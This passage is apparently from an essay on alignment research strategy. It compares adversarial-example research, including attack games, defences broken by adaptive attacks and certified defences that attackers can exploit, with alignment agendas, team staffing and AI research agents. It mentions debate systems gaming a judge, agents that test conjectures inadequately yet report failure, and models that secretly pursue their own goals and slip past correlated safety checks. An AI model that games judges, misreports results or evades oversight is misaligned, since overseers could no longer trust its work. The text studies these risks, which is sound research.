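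To study such failures, researchers agreed on a simple game. The attacker receives an image x with the correct label y and may add a change δ, provided that its size is at most ε. The attacker then looks for the change that most increases the model's loss L:

max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the most common version, no pixel value can change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel with the value 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the testers can find.

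The game is convenient because attackers can use the method that trains the network, changing the image to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), the researchers who proposed this way of measuring robustness meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

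The clear rules attracted a great deal of work. By July 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had used them. In August 2019, Carlini's *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* put the whole field at over 1,000 papers, with more than one new paper a day. His list of papers on adversarial examples, which stopped updating in September 2025, has 13,697 entries according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

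### The missing attacker

Most of the defence papers gave security as their motive, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an input that people couldn't distinguish from a particular original. They found none. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. The best-known example was a stop sign with subtle changes that confuse a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

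The rules were also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by 255, about 32 times the usual limit. A person would probably see no difference.

Gilmer and colleagues then tested the best defence available for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the rules. The defence failed completely when they changed only the background and left the digits easy to read. When they instead drew a line across the image at a random angle, they typically needed only six tries to find an error. Many other defences made more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended model did, so they were more vulnerable to an attacker who simply kept submitting unaltered images.

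Many defences did not work within the rules either. By 2018, Carlini and others had shown that 18 of them were weaker than reported. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) added 13 more from leading conferences, although their designers had tried to test them against attacks made to break them. In his talk, Carlini broke a defence from a top security conference by changing one character in its code. The original attack had moved the images in a direction that made the classifier more accurate. He reversed the direction, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

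### What researchers said in 2025 and 2026

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote that even this toy problem remained largely unsolved after a decade. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, largely blamed the lack of progress on researchers focusing narrowly on improving benchmark numbers and taking too little care over how they tested defences.

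The field has a respected leaderboard, RobustBench, which runs the same set of attacks on every model. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on the leaderboard's main list for small colour images, all published between 2018 and 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) selected ten of them, whose robust accuracies range from 43.21% to 70.69%. The most accurate of the ten dates from 2023 and ranks fifth on the leaderboard, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Progress has been real, but Carlini noted in 2024 that it had levelled off after 2020. If the earlier trend had continued, the best models would have reached around 90% by 2024.

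Rando and colleagues think the situation is worse for language models. Researchers can't define a harmful answer formally, attackers can write whatever they like, and people still find better attacks than automated search does. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the science should work on small, precisely defined problems, where they can at least measure progress.

This seems to contradict Gilmer and colleagues' call for more realistic attacks, but both papers argue that researchers should decide what their work is for. A defence meant to protect a product needs a plausible attacker, while a study meant to explain how networks fail can use an artificial game, as long as it doesn't claim to have made anything secure.

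Of the four causes, the replacement of a real target by a stand-in fits the history best. Gilmer and colleagues reported that the most successful defences essentially optimised the metric directly, and that the gains did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. The account by Schwinn and colleagues supports the claim that benchmarks played a role, but it is a judgement by people who know the field, not a measurement of the effect of publication incentives.

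The difference in speed explains little here. The rules hardly changed, so experimenters weren't testing an outdated theory. Schwinn and colleagues note that many defences failed against standard attacks that already existed when the papers came out, so the work lacked careful checking.

The early drift led researchers away from practical security, so urgent problems did not cause it. Four years after the critique, *Ares* (2022) still described the usual threat model as unmotivating to people who build machine learning systems. Urgent problems better explain the later move to language models, because many researchers left an unsolved formal problem for a more pressing one that they couldn't define. Some of them would reply that they had finally started to work on the right problem.

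### Where the comparison fails

Drift would probably be harder to notice in alignment. Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, and that he didn't think anyone could do this for a language model. Gilmer and colleagues could also compare the game with real spam and fraud, but nobody can compare an alignment experiment with the behaviour of a superintelligence, because none exists yet.

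In other respects, the three alignment agendas are in a better position than research on adversarial examples, which had a shared definition but mostly did not depend on a theory of how to make systems secure. The debate theorems have explicit conditions, so a theorist can check whether an experiment tests one of them. The agendas are also small enough for a few theorists to read most of the relevant results, which nobody could do in a field that produced more than one paper a day.

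Carlini also advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case. Researchers working on debate can't fully follow this advice, because debate trains systems to write text that persuades a judge. DeepMind's critic found this kind of weakness in its judge when it won by writing longer objections.

### When no experiment can correct the theory

A theory can also lose touch with its purpose even when all its proofs are correct, as with certified defences against adversarial examples. Researchers prove that no change to an input below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer, rather than testing the classifier against known attacks.

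One common method, randomised smoothing, works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify the copies, and use the most frequent answer.
3. Calculate the certified radius r from the share p₁ of copies that received this answer and the share p₂ that received the runner-up:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64, ignoring sampling error. A change to the pixels leaves the answer the same if its length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is below 0.64.

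The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, which is a great advantage over defences that only stop known attacks. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it doesn't show whether the classifier's answer is right. Suppose an attacker has already altered the cat image so that 90% of its noisy copies are classified as guacamole. The altered image gets the same radius of 0.64, which now guarantees that small changes won't change the label back to cat. They also describe a classifier that has learned nothing and gives every image the same label with a score of 0.75, yet can certify every image.

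They add that attackers can use the certificate to rule out places to search. The theorem is true, but it is a mistake to treat an answer that won't change as a sign that the system is secure. More experiments on certified radii would not have exposed any of this, because somebody had to compare the theorem with what a user needs.

Alignment theories can also go uncorrected because experiments can't easily refute them. Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, which show that a training method will reach a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Theorists have such guarantees for some kinds of reinforcement learning, but not for neural networks. If an experiment fails, a defender of the guarantee can always reply that the run was too short. Developmental interpretability's loosely defined "stages" and ARC's claim that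 good explanations exist are also hard to refute.

Experiments can also lose touch with a theory when its assumptions are false. Resolution aims to bring training practice as close as possible to its theorems, even if their assumptions don't strictly hold. That may be the best anyone can do, but then a model's behavior, good or bad, neither confirms nor contradicts the theorem. To learn from that behavior, the theorists have to state in advance how far an assumption can fail before they would stop relying on the theorem.

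They can also derive a rate. If a theorem predicts that the chance of failure is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, then four times as much data should halve it. If it falls by only a tenth in an experiment, that is a reason to doubt that the theorem's assumptions describe real training. ARC's conjecture about depth can be tested in this way.

Physicists once had a similar problem with the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Bowkis and colleagues say that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the idea without supporting evidence. The theory could still be tested, because the Earth's motion through the aether should have affected the measured speed of light. Michelson and Morley looked for this effect in 1887 and did not find it. Physicists gave up the idea only after Einstein published a better theory, special relativity, 18 years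 later.

Physicists could wait for their mistakes to be found, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not be able to, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Resolution partly addresses this problem by planning to use proofs and experiments as two separate filters against false progress. It accepts that its theories will be simplified and that there would be more to test even after a formal proof.

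### In defence of drift

An experiment can be worth more than the theory that prompted it. Ian Goodfellow, who helped define the small-perturbation game and co-wrote the 2018 critique, added a note to that paper in which he called research on small changes useful basic science when it reveals something fundamental about neural networks, and said it might still help security later. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also listed reasons to study defences besides stopping attackers. One is that robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy does not, since some models outperform people on ordinary images but do far worse on altered ones.

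The alignment agendas also have useful by-products, such as better estimates of rare outputs, the discovery of a previously unknown circuit in small language models, and less reward hacking in DeepMind's debate training. When an agenda's main goal is as unlikely to succeed as Christiano thinks ARC's is, a by-product that is useful whether or not that goal is met could well become the agenda's main achievement.

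Incremental work also trains people. Some of Rando's colleagues told him that jailbreak papers bring researchers into the field and build knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but still wanted researchers to choose more promising problems where possible.

This defence is convincing only if people judge the work by what it achieves. A better estimator of rare outputs is a success if testers use it, but a funder who counts it as progress towards ARC's theory will overestimate how close the theory is to working, and may not notice that nobody is testing the difficult part.

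### Four checks

A group can use four questions to find out whether its experiments still serve its theory:

1. Does the experiment name the assumption it tests?
2. Would any result change the theory?
3. Has a result ever done so?
4. How long did that take?

The group should answer the first two questions before an experiment starts. In a study of stability, for example, the plan could state that the prover-estimator protocol needs revision if most arguments turn out to be so delicate that debate works no better than checking steps at random. If the theorists and experimenters can't agree on any such result, the study may still produce a useful tool, but they should fund it as tool development.

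The last two questions are about an agenda's record. A new experiment can't fairly be judged by them, because theorists need time to respond. The table answers all four questions for the three agendas and shows how long after the experiment the theory changed.

| Agenda | Do experiments name the assumption? | Would a result change the theory? | Has one done so? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
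| Debate | Yes in the human debates of 2019 and 2020, but most later ones test a looser claim | Yes, for example if most real arguments are unstable | Yes, with cross-examination and obfuscated arguments | Months for the new rule, four and a half years for a protocol that deals with obfuscation |
| Heuristic arguments | Yes, since ARC adopted sampling as the standard to match | Yes for particular algorithms, but hardly for the main conjecture | Only in part, when ARC moved to simpler networks | By the following year |
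| Developmental interpretability | Yes in the 18-parameter network, loosely in language models | Yes for exact predictions, but unclear for stages | Yes, modestly, with a weaker link between SGD and Bayesian learning | No delay, since the same paper reported both |

In each row, at least one person who changed the theory or its direction had also worked on the experiment that prompted the change. But these are only a few cases, and publication dates don't show when the theorists first heard about a result.

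## Whom to hire next: a model, and what the groups have done

The theorists develop a version of the theory, the experimenters test it, and the theorists use the results to write the next version. A new theorist shortens the theory work and a new experimenter shortens the testing, but both take up some of the existing theorists' time.

### A model of one cycle

The formula below is an original illustration with invented numbers. Nobody has measured these quantities for debate, heuristic arguments or developmental interpretability. One cycle takes

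s/(1 − cm/n) + w/(fm) years.

- n is the number of theorists and m the number of experimenters.
- s is how many years the theory would take if the theorists did nothing else. This work is serial, so extra theorists don't reduce it.
- c is how much of a theorist's time each experimenter needs for supervision.
- w is how many person-years of relevant experiments the theorists need before they can write the next version.
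- f is the share of the experiments that bear on the theory.

Suppose two theorists work with seven experimenters, each of whom needs 5% of a theorist's time. Supervision then takes up 17.5% of each theorist's year, so one year's worth of theory takes 1.21 years. If the theory needs two person-years of experiments and every experiment is relevant, the seven experimenters finish them in 0.29 years, and the whole cycle takes 1.50 years.

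| Theorists | Experimenters | Relevant experiments | Years per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 100% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.42 |
| 2 | 7 | 50% | 1.78 |
| 2 | 8 | 50% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 50% | 1.70 |
| 2 | 7 | 75% | 1.59 |

With an eighth experimenter, the group finishes the experiments about two weeks sooner but the theory about two weeks later, so it saves no time. A third theorist who only shares the supervision saves about a month. If half the experiments are irrelevant, raising the relevant share to three quarters saves about ten weeks, more than either hire.

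Choosing better experiments takes theorists' time too. In the example, the gain from more relevant experiments would disappear if theorists spent about an hour and a quarter more per week with each experimenter.

Whether an eighth experimenter shortens the cycle depends heavily on c. A value of 0.05 means two hours in a 40-hour week. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, mentors at ARC meet each trainee for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. Those trainees mostly work on theory, so the comparison is rough. If all experiments are relevant, an eighth experimenter who needed one hour a week would shorten the cycle from 1.38 to 1.36 years. At three hours, the cycle would lengthen from 1.64 to 1.68 years. A group could find out which case applies to it by recording supervision time for a few months.

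The length of the theoretical work matters even more. If s is four years instead of one, the eighth experimenter lengthens the cycle from 5.13 to 5.25 years, and two theorists do best with only four experimenters. Debate may be closer to this case, because theorists took a long time to answer the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, theorists wait for the experiments to finish. In practice they can start on the next version while the experiments run, so slow experiments delay the work less.

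The model also gives all relevant experiments equal value, but one surprising result can save years of work on a false assumption. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled hiring Barnes at OpenAI, where her debates turned up obfuscated arguments. The model would count her as one more experimenter, but she showed the theorists which problem to work on.

Theorists aren't interchangeable either. A new one might start a separate line of work and leave the existing cycle as slow as before, as Soares's claim that strong researchers don't stack would predict. But the right one might reduce s. Chen, Li and Xun helped the prover-estimator theorem more by repairing its proof than they could have by supervising experiments.

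New staff also need training. Suppose the third theorist takes up a quarter of a colleague's time during the first year. Even if the newcomer supervises as well as everyone else, the cycle lengthens from 1.50 to 1.54 years, and the benefit comes only later. This is a reason to hire people who can already work independently and to start training the others early.

### Flat teams and tall teams

The share of relevant experiments probably depends on who decides what to test. No study has measured this in alignment research, but researchers who study science have examined how teams divide their work.

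Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, used 89,575 reports from four journals describing what each author had done. They counted an author as a leader for work such as conceiving or designing the study, interpreting results or writing. Other authors mainly collected data, ran analyses or commented. They called a team flat if a large share of its members led and tall if only a few did. They then trained a model to estimate the share of leaders on 16.4 million other papers.

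Flat teams produced more novel combinations of topics and were less likely to develop existing ideas. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern held when the researchers compared the same person on different teams and controlled for team size. They acknowledged that the causes were unclear. For instance, scientists may choose flatter teams for projects that are already more original.

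If only the two theorists in the example group lead, 22% of the team are leaders. If three experimenters also help design studies and interpret results, the share rises to 56%, above the 50% line that Xu and colleagues used to define tall teams. This would require no hiring. Xu and colleagues suggested that teams might be able to reorganise tasks instead of hiring or firing people. In a mixed agenda, an experimenter who helps write the question is also more likely to notice when an experiment no longer addresses it.

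*Not Just Large* (2026), a study of scientific teams in East Asia, points out that different definitions of leadership have led to opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation. This makes the result for flat teams less certain. One of the measures behind that result is also disputed, and researchers used the same measure to compare small and large teams.

### Does a small team have an advantage?

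The best-known argument for small teams comes from a preprint by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), later published in *Nature*. They studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams more often drew on older, less popular ideas and disrupted their fields, while large teams developed recent, popular ones. They recommended supporting both small and large teams.

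They measured disruption by how later papers cite a piece of work. If later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, it counts as disruptive. The index is

(A − B)/(A + B + C),

where A is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and C the number that cite only its references.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that the apparent advantage of small teams comes largely from the length of their reference lists. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references (A), 40 cite both (B) and 100 cite only the references (C), which gives an index of 0.10. Now suppose the same paper had a longer reference list. If 20 of the 60 later papers also cite one of the added references, A falls to 40 and B rises to 60. If another 100 papers cite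 only the added references, C rises to 200. The index is then −0.07, although the discovery is the same.

Larger teams cite more references on average. When Huang and Xie randomly removed references until teams of every size had similar numbers of them, larger teams scored higher on disruption. They also built an index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It was better than the original index at distinguishing six sets of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning papers, from ordinary work. Disruption also increased with team size on this index. The prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for comparable papers.

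This criticism also affects part of the evidence for flat teams, because Xu and colleagues used the same disruption index. They controlled for team size and authors' career ages, but this doesn't rule out an effect of reference lists. Their novelty result used topic keywords, so it avoids this problem.

These studies all count authors per paper, so they are weak evidence about how many people an organisation should employ. The debate theory papers had three to six original authors, whether they worked at a small group or a large company. The evidence on team size gives ARC or Resolution no good reason to stay small, though the evidence on flat teams modestly supports involving experimenters in choosing and interpreting experiments.

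### ARC recruits theorists and tests them first

ARC has mostly recruited theorists. In 2023, its theory team had three permanent members (Christiano, Xu and Hilton) and up to three temporary ones at a time. ARC said it needed people with a strong theoretical background more than before, because its work had reached specific problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Applicants did not need experience in alignment.

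ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and again in April 2025. By the second pause, it had four permanent members, only one more than in 2023. It had also added a second hiring stream, for people with some background in theory and some experience of experimental machine learning. ARC added this stream around the time its theorists adopted sampling as the standard to match.

ARC usually tries out researchers before offering them permanent jobs. It now takes visiting researchers all year round, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team joined this way. It has higher requirements for people who want a permanent job straight away. In 2025 it expected to invite a third to a half of its visitors to stay, so gaining one permanent researcher takes two or three visits if everyone accepts. At two hours of mentoring a week, three visits take about 60 hours of a theorist's time. It is worth giving that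 much time to avoid a mistaken permanent hire, especially for work where an interview can't show whether two people will think well together.

In August 2026, *Returning to ARC* announced that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the next few months, and would open another round of researcher hiring. The two jobs it described in detail were chief of staff and automation lead, neither of which would involve developing the theory.

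The chief of staff would take over almost everything except research direction, including recruitment, fundraising and project management. This could help the theory too. If one of the two theorists in the example spends a day a week on such work, the cycle takes 1.67 years instead of 1.50. Handing that work to the chief of staff would then save two months, twice as much as adding the third theorist.

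Christiano's time is especially scarce. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation one day a week and has joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee. These roles may reduce risks from AI more than another day at ARC would, but they leave him less time for the serial part of ARC's research.

The automation lead would build tools, secure access to models and computing power, and organise how ARC's researchers use AI. ARC's plans for a larger automation team are more tentative. It accepts expressions of interest from engineers but has no timetable for hiring them.

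### Timaeus adds theorists and sampling experts

In January 2026, Timaeus was recruiting mainly for experimental work. It wanted research scientists to run experiments on models with hundreds to tens of billions of parameters, and engineers to build the software for those experiments. The jobs were hourly contracts tied to grants of six months to a year. Contracts that short can cover several experiments, but they give little security to a theorist working on a problem that may take years.

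The next round, which closed in April, offered longer-term employment or contracts and listed more specialised roles. By then Timaeus had about 20 people. It was looking for three research scientists and an engineer, and described three kinds of scientist:

- An experimentalist would turn a research lead's ideas into experiments and scale them up to models with more than 10 billion parameters.
- A theorist would extend the mathematics of singular learning theory and connect it to predictions that experimenters could test.
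- A computational statistician would improve the random-walk methods that the agenda uses to take its measurements.

The third kind of scientist, an expert on sampling, could find out when the random walk goes wrong, which ordinary experimenters might not notice. Nobody can check the estimates for large models against exact values, so hiring more experimenters would only produce more estimates of uncertain accuracy. Knowing when the walk fails would make all the other measurements more useful.

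Timaeus also wanted experimentalists with enough theory to follow the direction of the research, and theorists who could derive predictions from formal results. Scientists reported to Murfet, the director of research, or to their project lead, while engineers reported to the director of engineering. Project leads can take over supervision from Murfet, who could not spend two hours a week with each of 20 people. Timaeus was not actively searching for leads, but it was open to applications from them and planned a fellowship for tenured academics.

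### Resolution's merger and its money

Resolution brings together researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team. Irving runs it, and Murfet is one of its founders. It launched under the name Sequent and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

The founders argued that a single organisation would let researchers combine ideas more quickly. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have few chances to build on one another's work. Resolution gave the example of a debate protocol with a safe equilibrium that ordinary training never reaches. Learning theorists might find which equilibria training can reach, and debate theorists could then design protocols around them. A larger organisation can also share the cost of security, which AI companies may require before giving outsiders access to their strongest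 models.

The funder Coefficient Giving has promised Resolution up to $160 million. The base amount is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on both how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. With this money, Resolution can pay well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities, although it doesn't match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

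The condition on the $52 million gives Resolution a reason to recruit quickly. That is sensible if success means finding people who can lead new research. If success came to mean reaching a hiring target, headcount would become a stand-in for progress, as benchmark scores did in research on adversarial examples.

Resolution plans to avoid some of the problems of size by giving a handful of research directors control over direction, hiring and culture in their own areas. In the model, this works only if others share the supervision. Suppose all 80 staff do research and five of them are directors. Each director then supervises 15 people, which at two hours a week per person would take three quarters of the director's time. With 40 staff, it would take about a third.

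Resolution does not currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring, because it wants to keep supervision manageable. This policy makes sense for one organisation, but Kidd had identified a shortage of research leads, and future leads need someone to train them. Resolution's founders acknowledged that they might take experienced people away from other new groups and reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. They hoped that partner organisations, grants and positions like academic postdocs would help.

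The clearest example of actual recruitment since the launch is an agent foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names the members as himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue the kind of theory MIRI used to pursue, including work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. More experienced researchers will join soon, and the team plans to take on interns and junior researchers later.

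Resolution thus added a second theoretical core before finishing the first. The new team may never speed up the proofs about debate, but its agenda could succeed if the others fail, and Kidd wanted the field to grow by adding such agendas. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority than technical safety research.

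A short deadline also limits what any single hire can achieve. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to host Tom Reed's summary of their interview, although he allows that it could take 10 to 20. In three years, the example group completes 2.0 cycles, or 2.1 with a third theorist. To complete many more, the group would have to speed up the theory work itself.

### AI agents and cheaper experiments

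AI agents now write code, run experiments and attempt proofs. In the model, their effect depends on which of these tasks they do well. The table assumes two theorists throughout and starts from the original example.

| What AI agents change | Experimenters | Years per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 1.50 |
| Experiments need a quarter of the human work | 7 | 1.28 |
| The same, with a smaller human team | 4 | 1.24 |
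| Experiments need a quarter of the human work, but supervision time doubles | 7 | 1.61 |
| Experiments need a quarter of the human work, but only a quarter are relevant | 7 | 1.50 |
| Theory takes half as long, but experiments stay the same | 7 | 0.89 |

When experiments take less effort to run, the group should have fewer experimenters, since each one still needs supervision. A group that keeps all seven experimenters and doubles the time its theorists spend checking results ends up slower than before. If agents cut the effort per experiment to a quarter but only a quarter of the experiments are relevant to the theory, the gain disappears.

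By April 2026, Timaeus said its main bottleneck had moved from doing work to verifying and supervising it. It compared managing AI assistants to supervising graduate students and favoured applicants who had done either. An experimenter who can check an agent's work without asking a theorist keeps c low, and that skill could become more valuable than being able to write the experiment.

Some experiments will stay hard no matter how easy the code becomes to write. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that models' back-and-forth arguments become inaccurate after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. A thousand automated debates of this kind would provide little evidence about the long debates that the theory describes.

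### Good engineering, bad research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents choose and run experiments. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about language models' personas, and the other was how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for using AI models and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

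The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault. People intervened to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The engineering was better than expected, since nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas similar to the original authors', but tested them on small or hand-picked datasets and gave up too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each spent less than half its budget for AI models. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after the few it tried had failed.

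This kind of mistake could do real harm in a theory group. If an agent tests a conjecture inadequately and reports that it failed, the theorists may abandon a correct idea. A long list of such failed experiments would also look like thorough work.

AI review did not fix the research. Other AI systems found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and kept the same approach. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

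Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Both questions were mainly experimental, so the results are little evidence of how well agents can prove theorems. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which might do better.

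### Can theory filter automated work?

Resolution's answer to unreliable agents is to check their results by both theory and experiment. Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which ten are right, and an experimental check accepts all ten along with a fifth of the wrong ones. Then 28 results pass, and about 36% of them are right. If a theoretical check is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the experimental check, about 14 results pass both, and nearly three quarters of them are right.

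A second check helps only if it catches some of the wrong results that the first accepts. A theorem and an experiment can share a mistake if, for example, both rely on the same definition of honesty or the same AI model produced both.

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving and Pfau, gave several reasons to expect shared mistakes. Agents may have the same training data and weights, and the people who review them may have the same blind spots. Training agents to satisfy reviewers also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues imagined ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but that all rely on one theory of how models behave. If each paper has a one in ten chance of missing such a model, all ten miss it once in ten billion cases when the chances are independent, but once in ten when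 they depend entirely on the same assumption.

They distinguished crisp tasks, such as proving a stated result, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as success. They expect people to be bad at supervising fuzzy tasks such as deciding which research directions deserve resources. In the model, this decision determines f, so agents may be least dependable where a better choice would help the group most. Resolution cites these concerns and is not confident that automation will work in time. It plans to rely on experienced researchers' judgement and collect data on how they make decisions, so that models can learn from it.

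Faster theory would help more than cheaper experiments. According to Reed's summary of the interview, Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. They can therefore catch some of their own errors without waiting for a person. Resolution pointed to a model's part in disproving a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points as evidence of rapid progress. If agents halved the time theory takes, the example group could finish three cycles instead of two in under three years.

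That requires agents to help with definitions as well as proofs, and Resolution's founders thought choosing good definitions might be the hardest part of mathematics. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expected that AI systems might remain poor at conceptual research for some time, and that even very capable ones would find it hard to divide up work over a short period. This is one of his reasons for developing ARC's theory now instead of leaving it to future models. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to find out how much AI could speed up the team's work, and he wrote that he wasn't sure how much it would.
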